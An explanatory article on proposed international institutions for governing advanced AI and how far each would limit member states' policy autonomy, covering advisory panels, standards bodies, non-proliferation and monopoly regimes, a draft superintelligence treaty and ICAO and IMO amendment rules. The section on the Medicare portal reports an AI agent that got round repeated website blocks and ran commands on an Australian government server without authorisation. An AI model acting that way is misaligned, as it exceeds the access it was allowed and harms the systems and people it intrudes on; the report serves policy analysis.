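# International institutions for governing advanced AI and the policy autonomy of member states

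## What is policy autonomy, and why would a state give any of it up over AI?

International institutions for governing advanced AI are bodies through which states would set, interpret or apply common rules for the most capable AI systems. Most of them exist only as proposals. Interest has grown fast. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, against five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The designs range from purely advisory scientific panels to regulators that could inspect and certify. Anything beyond advice would narrow what member governments may decide for themselves. Supporters accept that loss because they think no government can manage the risks alone. Critics expect governments to give up valuable autonomy in exchange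 for protection they may never get.

### Autonomy, sovereignty and control

Policy autonomy is a government's practical freedom to choose its own laws and regulations. Legal sovereignty is a formal status. A sovereign state answers to no higher lawmaker, and a treaty generally binds it only if it consents. A state can easily have full sovereignty but little autonomy. For example, a small country that sells most of its machinery to one large neighbour may copy the neighbour's product rules word for word because its factories cannot afford to build two versions. Its parliament has the legal power to set different rules for machinery but almost no practical freedom to do so. A state that signs a treaty uses its sovereignty to give up some autonomy, and usually keeps the legal power to leave.

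Effective control is a government's ability to bring about the outcome it wants, which may require other states to act too. A country at the lower end of a polluted river has the autonomy to pass any water-quality law it likes, but it lacks effective control because the water will still arrive dirty. If it joins a treaty that limits what every country on the river may discharge, it gives up some autonomy over its own factories and gets cleaner water.

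Advocates of international AI rules propose the same exchange. Trade scholars have debated it for decades. John Ruggie used the term "embedded liberalism" for open trade that leaves room for domestic social policy, and Dani Rodrik described a trilemma in which no country can fully have deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics at once.

How much autonomy a state gives up by making a commitment depends on how binding the commitment is, how precise it is, and how much authority it delegates to a third party. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used these features in 2000 to describe a scale from hard to soft law. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) applies that scale to AI, with treaties and statutes at the hard end and recommendations, standards, declarations and codes of conduct at the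 soft end.

A declaration that members "should" carry out safety testing creates no legal duty, but a treaty that says they "shall" does. Either text could call for "adequate" testing or specify the tests, the pass mark and how many hours a developer has to report a failure. Each member might judge its own compliance, or the members might delegate that decision to a tribunal, secretariat or committee.

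How much autonomy a state gives up depends more on how the features of a commitment combine than on any one of them. A binding but vague duty takes away little autonomy while each government judges its own compliance. If a tribunal judges compliance instead, it may decide years after ratification what "adequate" meant, leaving the government with an obligation its parliament never considered. A government that cares about its autonomy may therefore prefer a strict, detailed rule to a loose one that somebody else will interpret.

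### Why the risks cross borders

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same system may write software, answer questions about chemistry and search a network for weaknesses. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual case for treating such systems as an international problem. Academics wrote it with staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that an international body would regulate. People can use an AI product from almost anywhere, so someone in a country with lax rules can turn it against targets in a country with strict ones. Accidents can also spread across borders. The paper cautiously concludes that national regulation may fail to manage these risks even inside the country that adopts it.

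This gets harder as AI capabilities get cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects a given capability to become ten times cheaper within about a year. The two figures measure slightly different things, but if either is right, a dangerous capability that only a few rich companies have today will soon reach many more developers in more countries.

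Governments also compete over AI because they see economic and military advantage in it, and one that regulates strictly may worry about losing business to one that does not. Tallberg and colleagues warn of a regulatory race to the bottom, and point out that the large developers are multinationals that can operate in several jurisdictions.

Many of AI's harms, however, stay within one country. Tallberg and colleagues mention Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated check on social security payments that wrongly issued 400,000 debts, which the government later rescinded. They also mention a Dutch algorithm that pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly demanding that they repay child benefits. Both governments had all the power they needed to prevent this damage without a treaty.

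### The Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 is a better test because a foreign company's system caused it. On 18 June, researchers at OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, used an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for instance by browsing websites and running code. Australian government websites repeatedly blocked the agent, and it found a way around the blocks, according to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Press conference* (2026).

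The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia for spending data on the national health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or credentials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the incident "very serious", in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

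Australia did not know about the breach for 83 days. It took place early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, but the government still had no formal notice. The notice arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

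Canberra could do a good deal without anyone's permission. It repaired and hardened the server, started a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency, and set up a taskforce. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. These were still plans, and according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the published recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but create no duty yet.

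Existing law gave the government less power to act. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. That is probably too definite, since Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges. Federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

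Australia could not stop the agent before it arrived. OpenAI was running it internally, without the safeguards usual in its public products, and no Australian official had the power to examine it. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). She proposed making companies follow Australian rules if they want to operate in Australia. That should work on a company with many Australian customers, but it would do little about a developer with none, whose agents can reach Australian servers just as easily.

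FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Albanese treated the incident, and similar intrusions into US government websites, as proof that the world needs common rules. The evidence is mixed. The weakness in the server was Australia's own, and so was the failure to notice the intrusion. A national reporting law with penalties might well have cut most of the delay. The US government has full legal authority over OpenAI and still failed to keep the company's agents out of its own sites, so authority over a developer does not guarantee control. The case for international rules is stronger for the earlier stage of testing, safeguards and monitoring inside a foreign company, which Australians had reason to care about but no means to require.

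### Two countries and a safety test

An example shows why the other country might not require the testing without an agreement. Suppose that countries A and B each host AI developers, and each must decide whether to make them test their systems for safety. Testing costs the country that requires it 3 and makes AI safer everywhere, which is worth 2 to each country. If both require testing, each gains 2 from its own testing and 2 from the other's, pays 3, and ends with 1. If only A requires it, A gains 2 and pays 3, ending with −1, while B gains 2 and pays nothing. If neither does, both get 0. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

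| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not test** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by not testing. If B does not test, A gets −1 by testing and 0 by not testing. A therefore gains 1 by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 0, although both would have preferred that they both test and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though neither government is foolish or ill-informed, and more autonomy would not help, since each is already free to test. A treaty helps if it lowers a country's payoff from skipping by more than 1, whether through a fine, lost market access or damage to its reputation. Each country then does better by testing, provided it expects the others to catch it if it cheats.

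Suppose testing costs a country *c* and gives every country, including the one that tests, a benefit of *b*. A country will test on its own if *b* is greater than *c*, but testing is worthwhile for a group of *n* countries if *nb* is greater than *c*. The dilemma arises when *b* < *c* < *nb*, and this range widens as more countries share the benefit. For example, if there are ten countries, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, one country's testing is worth 20 to the group, but that country loses 1 by going first.

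Suppose instead that better tools bring the cost of testing down to 1. If both countries test, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 2. Each country now does better by testing, whether the other tests (3 rather than 2) or doesn't (1 rather than 0), so both test without a treaty. They may still want to exchange methods or results, but they have little reason left to bind themselves. Joint research that makes testing cheaper could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would without reducing either country's autonomy.

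Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, and the symmetry of the example makes the case for a treaty look stronger than it is. In the Medicare incident, the developer was American and the server was Australian. If the United States had required stricter testing, American companies would have borne the cost and Australians would have received part of the benefit. A country in Australia's position has few frontier developers of its own to restrain, so it would have to offer something else in return, such as access to its market or support on another issue.

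### The case for keeping authority national

One argument against pooling is that it weakens voters' control over the rules. A voter who dislikes a national AI law can help vote out the people who passed it. The Dutch government resigned over the child benefits affair. In the Medicare case, the public learned of the nine days because a minister released almost 100 pages of internal emails and text messages after a single senator's request. Voters cannot dismiss an international secretariat, and a treaty binds the next government as firmly as the one that signed it, even if the new government won office by promising the opposite. Delegation makes the problem worse because the rule can change after the vote. Tallberg and colleagues favour more research on global AI governance and leave open how far the emerging arrangements are even minimally democratic.

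The usual reply is that Australian voters had no say over OpenAI's safeguards in June either. That is true, and it shows that national accountability is already incomplete. An international body would fix this only if Australians had real influence there, which a small member cannot take for granted.

Governments also want different things. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington has criticized Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. At the UN in September 2026, Albanese argued for safeguards on AI, while President Trump attacked calls to slow it down. Better information might narrow such disagreements, but much of the difference lies in how a society weighs safety against growth, which experts cannot settle.

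In the two-country example, this could mean that testing still costs each country 3, but each country's testing is worth 2 to A and only 1 to B. If both test, A still gains 1, but B gets a benefit of 2 at a cost of 3. That leaves B with −1, so it would be better off if neither tested. A could try to compensate B, but B would need at least 1, which is A's entire gain. A treaty requiring both to test would therefore create no net gain to share and would only shift a loss onto the country with the greater tolerance for risk.

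The last objection is that nobody yet knows which rules work. Ball notes that several laws and proposals used thresholds on a model's characteristics to decide which models to regulate. Many of those thresholds would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from additional training at a later stage, even though these were plainly among the most advanced systems. A country that writes a poor threshold can correct it, and other countries can learn from the mistake. If every country has adopted the same threshold, they all make the same mistake and have no alternative to compare it with. Ball himself proposes a domestic system in which government would authorise several private oversight bodies, developers would opt in, and the different approaches would compete. His reasoning applies at least as well to states, which differ more from one another than private certifiers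 in one country do.

The argument for letting states experiment applies less well where a failed experiment hurts people in other countries. A bad welfare algorithm harms the citizens of the government that bought it, who can vote against that government at the next election. A weak rule on testing AI agents may harm people abroad who had no part in choosing it. For that kind of risk, a minimum standard that members may exceed but not fall below rules out some experiments and allows the rest. The objections from values and from ignorance remain, because members must still agree on the minimum, but they have much less to agree on than if they had to write one law for everyone.

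Governments have accepted similar limits before, in trade through the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT, 1947) and the World Trade Organization (WTO, 1995). Other bodies cover aviation (the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO, 1947), nuclear energy (the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA, 1957), food standards (the Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1963) and money laundering (the Financial Action Task Force, FATF, 1989).

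## What bodies have been proposed, and what could each require of a state?

Most designs for an AI body copy one of these older organisations or revive a plan that governments once rejected. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus, coordinating regulation or enforcing restrictions. A government can infer little from a body's function about how much autonomy it would lose. "Coordinating regulation" could mean a forum where officials compare drafts, or an agency whose detailed rules every member must enact. Comparing what each body could require is more useful, and the mildest proposals require almost nothing.

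### Advice, research and access

Ho and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Experts from many countries would study questions such as how regulation affects innovation and which AI capabilities have both civilian and military uses. If the Commission followed the IPCC's procedures, member states would nominate the experts. Officials would approve the main documents line by line, but could not insert anything that contradicted the experts' underlying report. Members would not have to change any law. A government could permit a type of system that the Commission had found dangerous, though it might have to justify that decision at home.

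The Commission might have little settled science to report. For the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 authors from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Huw Roberts, whose criticism Maas and Villalobos report, points out that nearly two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. AI has no such record, and companies hold much of the evidence and can refuse to release it. Where the science is limited, experts have more room to argue for their governments' interests. Ho and colleagues accept that a Commission with broad membership may fail to reach agreement, and that smaller, less formal panels may keep up better. The UN has since created an advisory scientific panel on AI.

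Geoff Mulgan and colleagues would add a standard database of AI incidents and a register of crucial systems, both run by a Global AI Observatory. The database's value would depend on whether companies had to report to it. If reporting to such a database had been voluntary, OpenAI would still have had little reason to report the Medicare breach any sooner.

Joint research would also leave national law unchanged. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe resembles CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. It would bring together leading researchers, give them large amounts of computing power, and negotiate access to advanced models with the companies that own them. Companies and civil society could take part alongside governments. Of the proposed bodies, this one has the best chance of making safety testing cheap enough that governments would require it without a treaty. However,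 developers may refuse to share their models because a visiting researcher could copy them. The project might also draw safety specialists away from the companies where they can do the most good.

The Frontier AI Collaborative, also proposed by Ho and colleagues, would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Their model is Gavi, a partnership of governments and private bodies that funds vaccines for poor countries. Access may do little for a country that lacks reliable internet, trained staff or local firms to use the AI. The goal of sharing powerful AI also conflicts with the need to prevent misuse, because any system worth sharing may be capable of harm.

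A body that shares technology can reduce its members' autonomy if it attaches conditions. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos summarise, explain that such a bargain could work with a country that has no hope of catching up, because it loses little by abandoning the race and gains a share of the technology. The leader keeps its lead and has one fewer rival cutting corners. A close competitor has much more to lose, so the countries whose restraint would matter most are the least likely to accept.

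### Common standards and checks on compliance

The Advanced AI Governance Organization proposed by Ho and colleagues could press governments to change their laws. Its membership might be limited to governments or also include companies and civil society groups. It would write safety standards, help national regulators apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

The proposal does not specify how strong that monitoring would be, and how much autonomy states would lose depends heavily on it. Each state might report on itself, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. FATF and ICAO go further and examine whether each country has adopted suitable rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. The most intrusive version would send inspectors to large data centres, roughly as the IAEA sends them to nuclear sites. Even standards without legal force can change national law. Many states outside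 FATF follow its standards because they believe it is in their interest.

Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave each member state to run its own regulator. Rumman Chowdhury proposes a body whose decisions would bind companies directly. AI companies would fund it without conditions, and it could order them to change a generative AI system or stop its use. The body could therefore halt a product in a country whose law permitted it, even if that country's government had broken no obligation.

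A standards body also has to keep up with the technology. International negotiations are slow, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The IAEA's slow development is a discouraging precedent. Governments founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons with the 1968 treaty, but its inspectors gained stronger powers only in 1997. Setting the right scope is just as difficult. Billions of people use AI for ordinary purposes, and an organisation that set its threshold too low would regulate domestic matters that don't need a treaty.

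In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. The closest existing body is the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators work together on threats to the financial system. Maas and Villalobos write that the AI board would coordinate national regulators and international standard-setters, and try to stop companies from escaping rules by moving their legal home. It might also govern open-source AI and block uploads of highly dangerous models.

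These tasks need very different amounts of authority. Regulators can coordinate under laws they already have. Blocking an upload requires the power to order its removal in every country where a server could host the file, because one refusal would leave it available to everyone. A body that reacts to emergencies may also act too late, since people could copy a published model many times before the board met.

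### Non-proliferation, verification and monopoly

Civilian standards would do little to restrain a defence ministry. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) therefore ask how governments might avoid racing each other to build military AI. They compare three kinds of regime and conclude that it is too early to say which is most feasible.

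Under non-proliferation, a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading, and compensate other states with a share of the benefits. The model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return they receive help with civilian nuclear power. In an AI version, other states might lose access to the most powerful chips but still use advanced systems over the internet, on terms that the owners set.

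The loss of autonomy falls almost entirely on excluded countries, which helps explain why this regime is the easiest to establish. Powerful states do not have to give up their lead or admit inspectors. They may not need the consent of the countries they exclude, since a supplier can restrict its exports on its own. But sponsors lose interest as the threat fades, as when the West's strict Cold War committee on export controls gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Powerful states also tend to ignore violations by their friends.

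According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the case for non-proliferation depends partly on whether the incentive to take risks eventually falls. With nuclear weapons, it fell once the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after an attack. Another warhead then gave little advantage, and the two countries were able to agree on reductions. If each advance in AI keeps giving its owner a large advantage, the states still allowed to develop it will keep racing. Non-proliferation would then reduce the number of states in the race without making those that remain more careful.

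Verifiable limits would bind the great powers too. States might enforce the limits on each other with help from an outside monitor, or an international body might have the power to stop a large training run, the computation that produces a model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it even though the convention's leading members could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, then withdrew when the technology began to look workable.

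Timing explains much of this reluctance. Suppose a secret project needs seven months to produce a decisive advantage. If inspectors take six months to discover it and other governments need three more to stop it, the treaty fails even though the inspectors did their job. Earlier detection would require closer inspection, which governments resist because it may expose their secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a cap could make matters worse by keeping several rivals level, all close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

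An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI work in a single body and forbid members to do it themselves. Members would give up more freedom but might face less surveillance, because it is easier to check that a country has no large AI facility than to check what it does inside a permitted one.

The main precedent is a failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. A US government committee associated with Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that a system relying on inspection and "police-like methods" offered no prospect of security, because national rivalries would undermine it. The committee proposed that an international agency should control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards.

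Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. His plan would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed punishment for a violation, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and refused to surrender its veto, and the plan never took effect. Each side's preferred sequence would have left the other exposed for a time. President Truman also insisted that the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, would never build one. If he believed that, he had little reason to offer better terms.

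In a proposal that Maas and Villalobos summarise, Andrea Miotti would give one international facility the sole right to develop advanced AI and ban training above a set amount of computing everywhere else. This monopoly would face the same problem of sequence as Baruch's. It might have one advantage over Baruch's, since AI development may concentrate in a few hands anyway as costs rise and leaders pull ahead. But whoever captured the body would hold enormous power, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate to trust richer ones with it.

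### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most demanding rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They believe companies are not on track to make such a system safe before building it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), an earlier draft with a similar aim, draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

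The MIRI draft regulates AI training by the amount of arithmetic it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Members could permit training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and members would have to ban anything larger, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum.

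Members would also have to keep any large group of AI chips in a monitored facility. The limit outside is the computing power of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the time needed for a secret training run on the largest unmonitored group is at least

time = FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

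Under the chip limit, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years at full speed, and real runs take longer because chips are rarely fully busy. Further training of an existing model is easier to hide. At 10²³ FLOP, it would take 73 days at full speed, or about five months at half speed. The limit would therefore greatly slow a large secret project, but would not by itself rule out illegal improvements to an existing model.

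Better training methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without reporting anything. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and other ways of advancing towards superintelligence. This extends international control beyond data centres to universities. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, whose compliance governments would check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

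The inspection powers are equally strong. Before a run that needs approval, a member would have to give the agreement's technical body access to all training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be physically present, and work could not start until both approved in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the system showed worrying abilities. Members could also face challenge inspections for suspected violations. A government could not defend an unauthorised run above the limits by claiming that its purpose was harmless, because the draft treats any such run as aimed at superintelligence.

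In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would at first sit on the Executive Council, which runs the agreement. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The proposal leaves most verification to the two governments, partly to limit the loss of autonomy. That helps the United States and China, but France or India would need permission from both for a medium-sized training run and would have no vote on the rules. More countries might join the Council later, by negotiation.

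Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think may take decades. They suggest waiting for evidence such as a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions. Whatever notice it gave, a government that left would lose the right to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, which Article I reserves for members. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. These measures would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

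A country that refused to sign would therefore have no treaty obligations but would still lose the technology. Whether that is defensible depends largely on the danger. If one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a single country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose, and it is hard to see how members could leave that country alone. If the danger is smaller or much further off, two great powers would be controlling other countries' computing for little benefit. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, but reply that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply depends on their forecast that somebody will build superintelligence if nobody stops them.

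### Doing without a new body

Governments could instead extend existing institutions. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment and Roberts et al. each set out a version of this approach. The result would be what scholars call a regime complex, a group of overlapping institutions with no single authority over them. The International Civil Aviation Organization could handle AI in aircraft, the International Maritime Organization AI in ships, and the International Telecommunication Union AI in networks, while the G20 group of large economies coordinated their work. Maas and Villalobos observe that governments have increasingly preferred extending old norms and institutions to founding new ones, and that the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

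This would preserve more autonomy, because each institution has only the powers that its members have already given it. A government could accept rules for AI in aircraft and reject them for hospitals. But a general-purpose system does not belong to any one industry. No transport body, for example, would have had reason to test the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Overlapping institutions also favour governments with enough staff to attend every meeting and choose the forum that suits them.

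Private bodies could set rules without a treaty. Ball proposed competing private overseers for use within one country, but if several governments recognised the same overseers, a single certificate could be valid in all of their markets. Any government could withdraw its recognition. Private rules can also apply where public ones do not exist. A biosecurity initiative that planned to screen orders for synthetic DNA pointed out that 94% of countries had no national oversight of research that could be misused.

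Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the best-known example of self-regulation, a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Scientists had paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and agreed on safety measures at the meeting. Their rules shaped later practice and allowed the research to resume, but professional disapproval did not prevent the later birth of gene-edited babies. Self-regulation works best when experts agree and have little to gain by breaking the rules, whereas AI developers disagree about the risks and stand to make a great deal of money. A private scheme could still improve the conduct of companies that join it, but governments would have to deal with those that stay out.

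### The proposals compared

| Body | Who decides | What a member must do | What it may still decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Experts, perhaps with officials approving the main documents | Nothing beyond taking part | All of its AI law |
| AI Safety Project | Not settled; governments, companies and researchers could take part | Contribute money, staff or computing power | All of its AI law |
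| Frontier AI Collaborative | Not settled; a partnership of governments and companies | Contribute resources, and perhaps accept safety rules in return for access | Everything outside the conditions of access |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Adopt standards, then report on itself or accept outside checks | How to enforce the standards, and whatever they leave out |
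| Geotechnology Stability Board | National regulators working with standard-setters | Coordinate its rules, and perhaps block dangerous uploads | Most domestic AI policy |
| Non-proliferation regime | The powers that hold the technology | Holders control exports and follow norms of use; others give up the technology | Holders: their own development. Others: how to use the services they receive |
| Verifiable limits | States together, or an international body | Keep development under a cap and accept verification | Work below the cap |
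| International monopoly | One international body under a treaty | Give up the most advanced development and the inputs it needs | Less advanced work, and how to use what the body shares |
| MIRI draft agreement | The United States and China at first | Ban large training runs, restrict research, and admit inspectors | Training below 10²² FLOP, and most uses of existing AI |
| Existing institutions | The members of each institution | Follow the rules it has accepted, as they extend to AI | Everything outside those institutions' powers |
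| Private governance across borders | Private overseers that governments authorise | Supervise the overseers, and perhaps accept certificates from abroad | Which overseers to recognise, and how to treat companies that stay out |

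## How would an international body adopt and change its rules?

Rules for advanced AI would need frequent revision. The thresholds that Ball criticised would already have missed some of the most advanced systems, and negotiators cannot list the tests that a system two years away will need. A government that joined an AI body would therefore accept both its present rules and its procedure for changing them. After ten years most of the rules might be new, so the government's autonomy would depend at least as much on whether it could refuse a change as on what it signed. Designers of AI bodies have mostly left open whether members could refuse changes. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and majority voting among the questions still to settle, along with how a body should update its mandate.

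The traditional way to change a treaty is to amend it and wait for governments to ratify the new text, which is very slow. Under *The Chicago Convention* (1944), the treaty that created ICAO, an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in ICAO's Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of all members. It binds only the states that ratify it, although the Assembly may decide that a state that fails to ratify in time will lose its membership. An amendment enlarging ICAO's governing Council took from 1990 to 2002, and one to the paragraph on the treaty's official languages took from 1977 to 1999. Treaties on technical subjects therefore often put their detailed rules in annexes, which governments can change more easily.

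### Consensus

A group decides by consensus when no member formally objects. Members that dislike a proposal can still let it pass by staying silent. No government can be bound by a decision it formally objects to, so members don't need a right to opt out. The WTO makes most of its decisions this way, and the MIRI draft agreement would have its Executive Council use the same rule.

A body that decides by consensus can act only when its least willing member agrees. In 1996, at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, India blocked a nearly finished treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could decide by vote, and states approved it by 158 votes to three. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries, including India, must all ratify it first. The Conference has not agreed on a treaty since then.

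A veto protects a government from rule changes it opposes, but it also keeps every other member under the old rule. In an AI body with wide membership, a single government that preferred an existing test could keep it as the official test for several generations of systems after the one it was written for.

### ICAO: a council vote and a right to differ

Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's 193 members promise to work together to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. They elect 36 members to a Council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments are enough to adopt one. A majority of all members can then block the standard under Article 90 by registering their disapproval.

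A state that cannot or will not comply with an ICAO standard does not need permission to depart from it, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to tell ICAO how its own rules differ. If the standard is an amended one, the state must do this within 60 days. ICAO then passes the information to every other member.

According to ICAO's outline of its process, a standard usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. States then have three months to disapprove, and the standard becomes effective about four months after adoption and applies four months after that, roughly 32 months in total. If an AI computing threshold took as long, and computing needs fell threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a system that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the threshold was proposed would need only about 5 × 10²² when it began to apply, roughly a nineteenth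 as much.

States often use the right to differ. In March 2024 the ICAO Council considered 13 amendments on matters that EU law also covers. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) shows that EU law then differed from ten of them, and that the EU prepared notices of those differences. Two of the differences had little to do with disagreement, since the EU had expected to change its law in time but work at its aviation safety agency ran late. Member states agreed to declare those two differences three weeks after the new standards had started to apply.

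Departing from an international standard can also be expensive for a country's airlines. If an aircraft falls short of an international airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of each country it enters. Airlines will therefore usually want their government to comply, whatever it thinks of the standard.

Even a large administration can struggle to keep up with ICAO's Council. The EU usually needs two to three months to agree on a position, but ICAO sometimes issues the final papers only ten working days before the vote. European representatives once had to ask for a postponement, a request that the Commission calls extremely rare. ICAO acknowledges that its members struggle to keep pace with frequent amendments. The United States noted in a paper for ICAO's Assembly that changing a standard's starting date after publication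 takes another amendment. A small country without a specialised aviation agency may comply with a standard, depart from it or fall behind without deliberately choosing to.

### IMO: silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) administers the main treaty on ship safety, the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974). The 1960 version required two-thirds of governments to expressly accept each amendment. Governments adopted several sets of amendments from 1966 onwards, but too few governments then accepted them, and by 1974 it was simpler to write a new convention.

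The new convention reversed the effect of doing nothing. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces, works as follows for most technical rules:

- Two-thirds of the governments voting in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopt an amendment.
- The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting choose it.
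- It fails if more than one-third of all the governments in the treaty object during that period, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
- Otherwise it comes into force six months later for everyone except the objectors.

Changes to the treaty's articles and its opening chapter still need express acceptance by two-thirds of governments.

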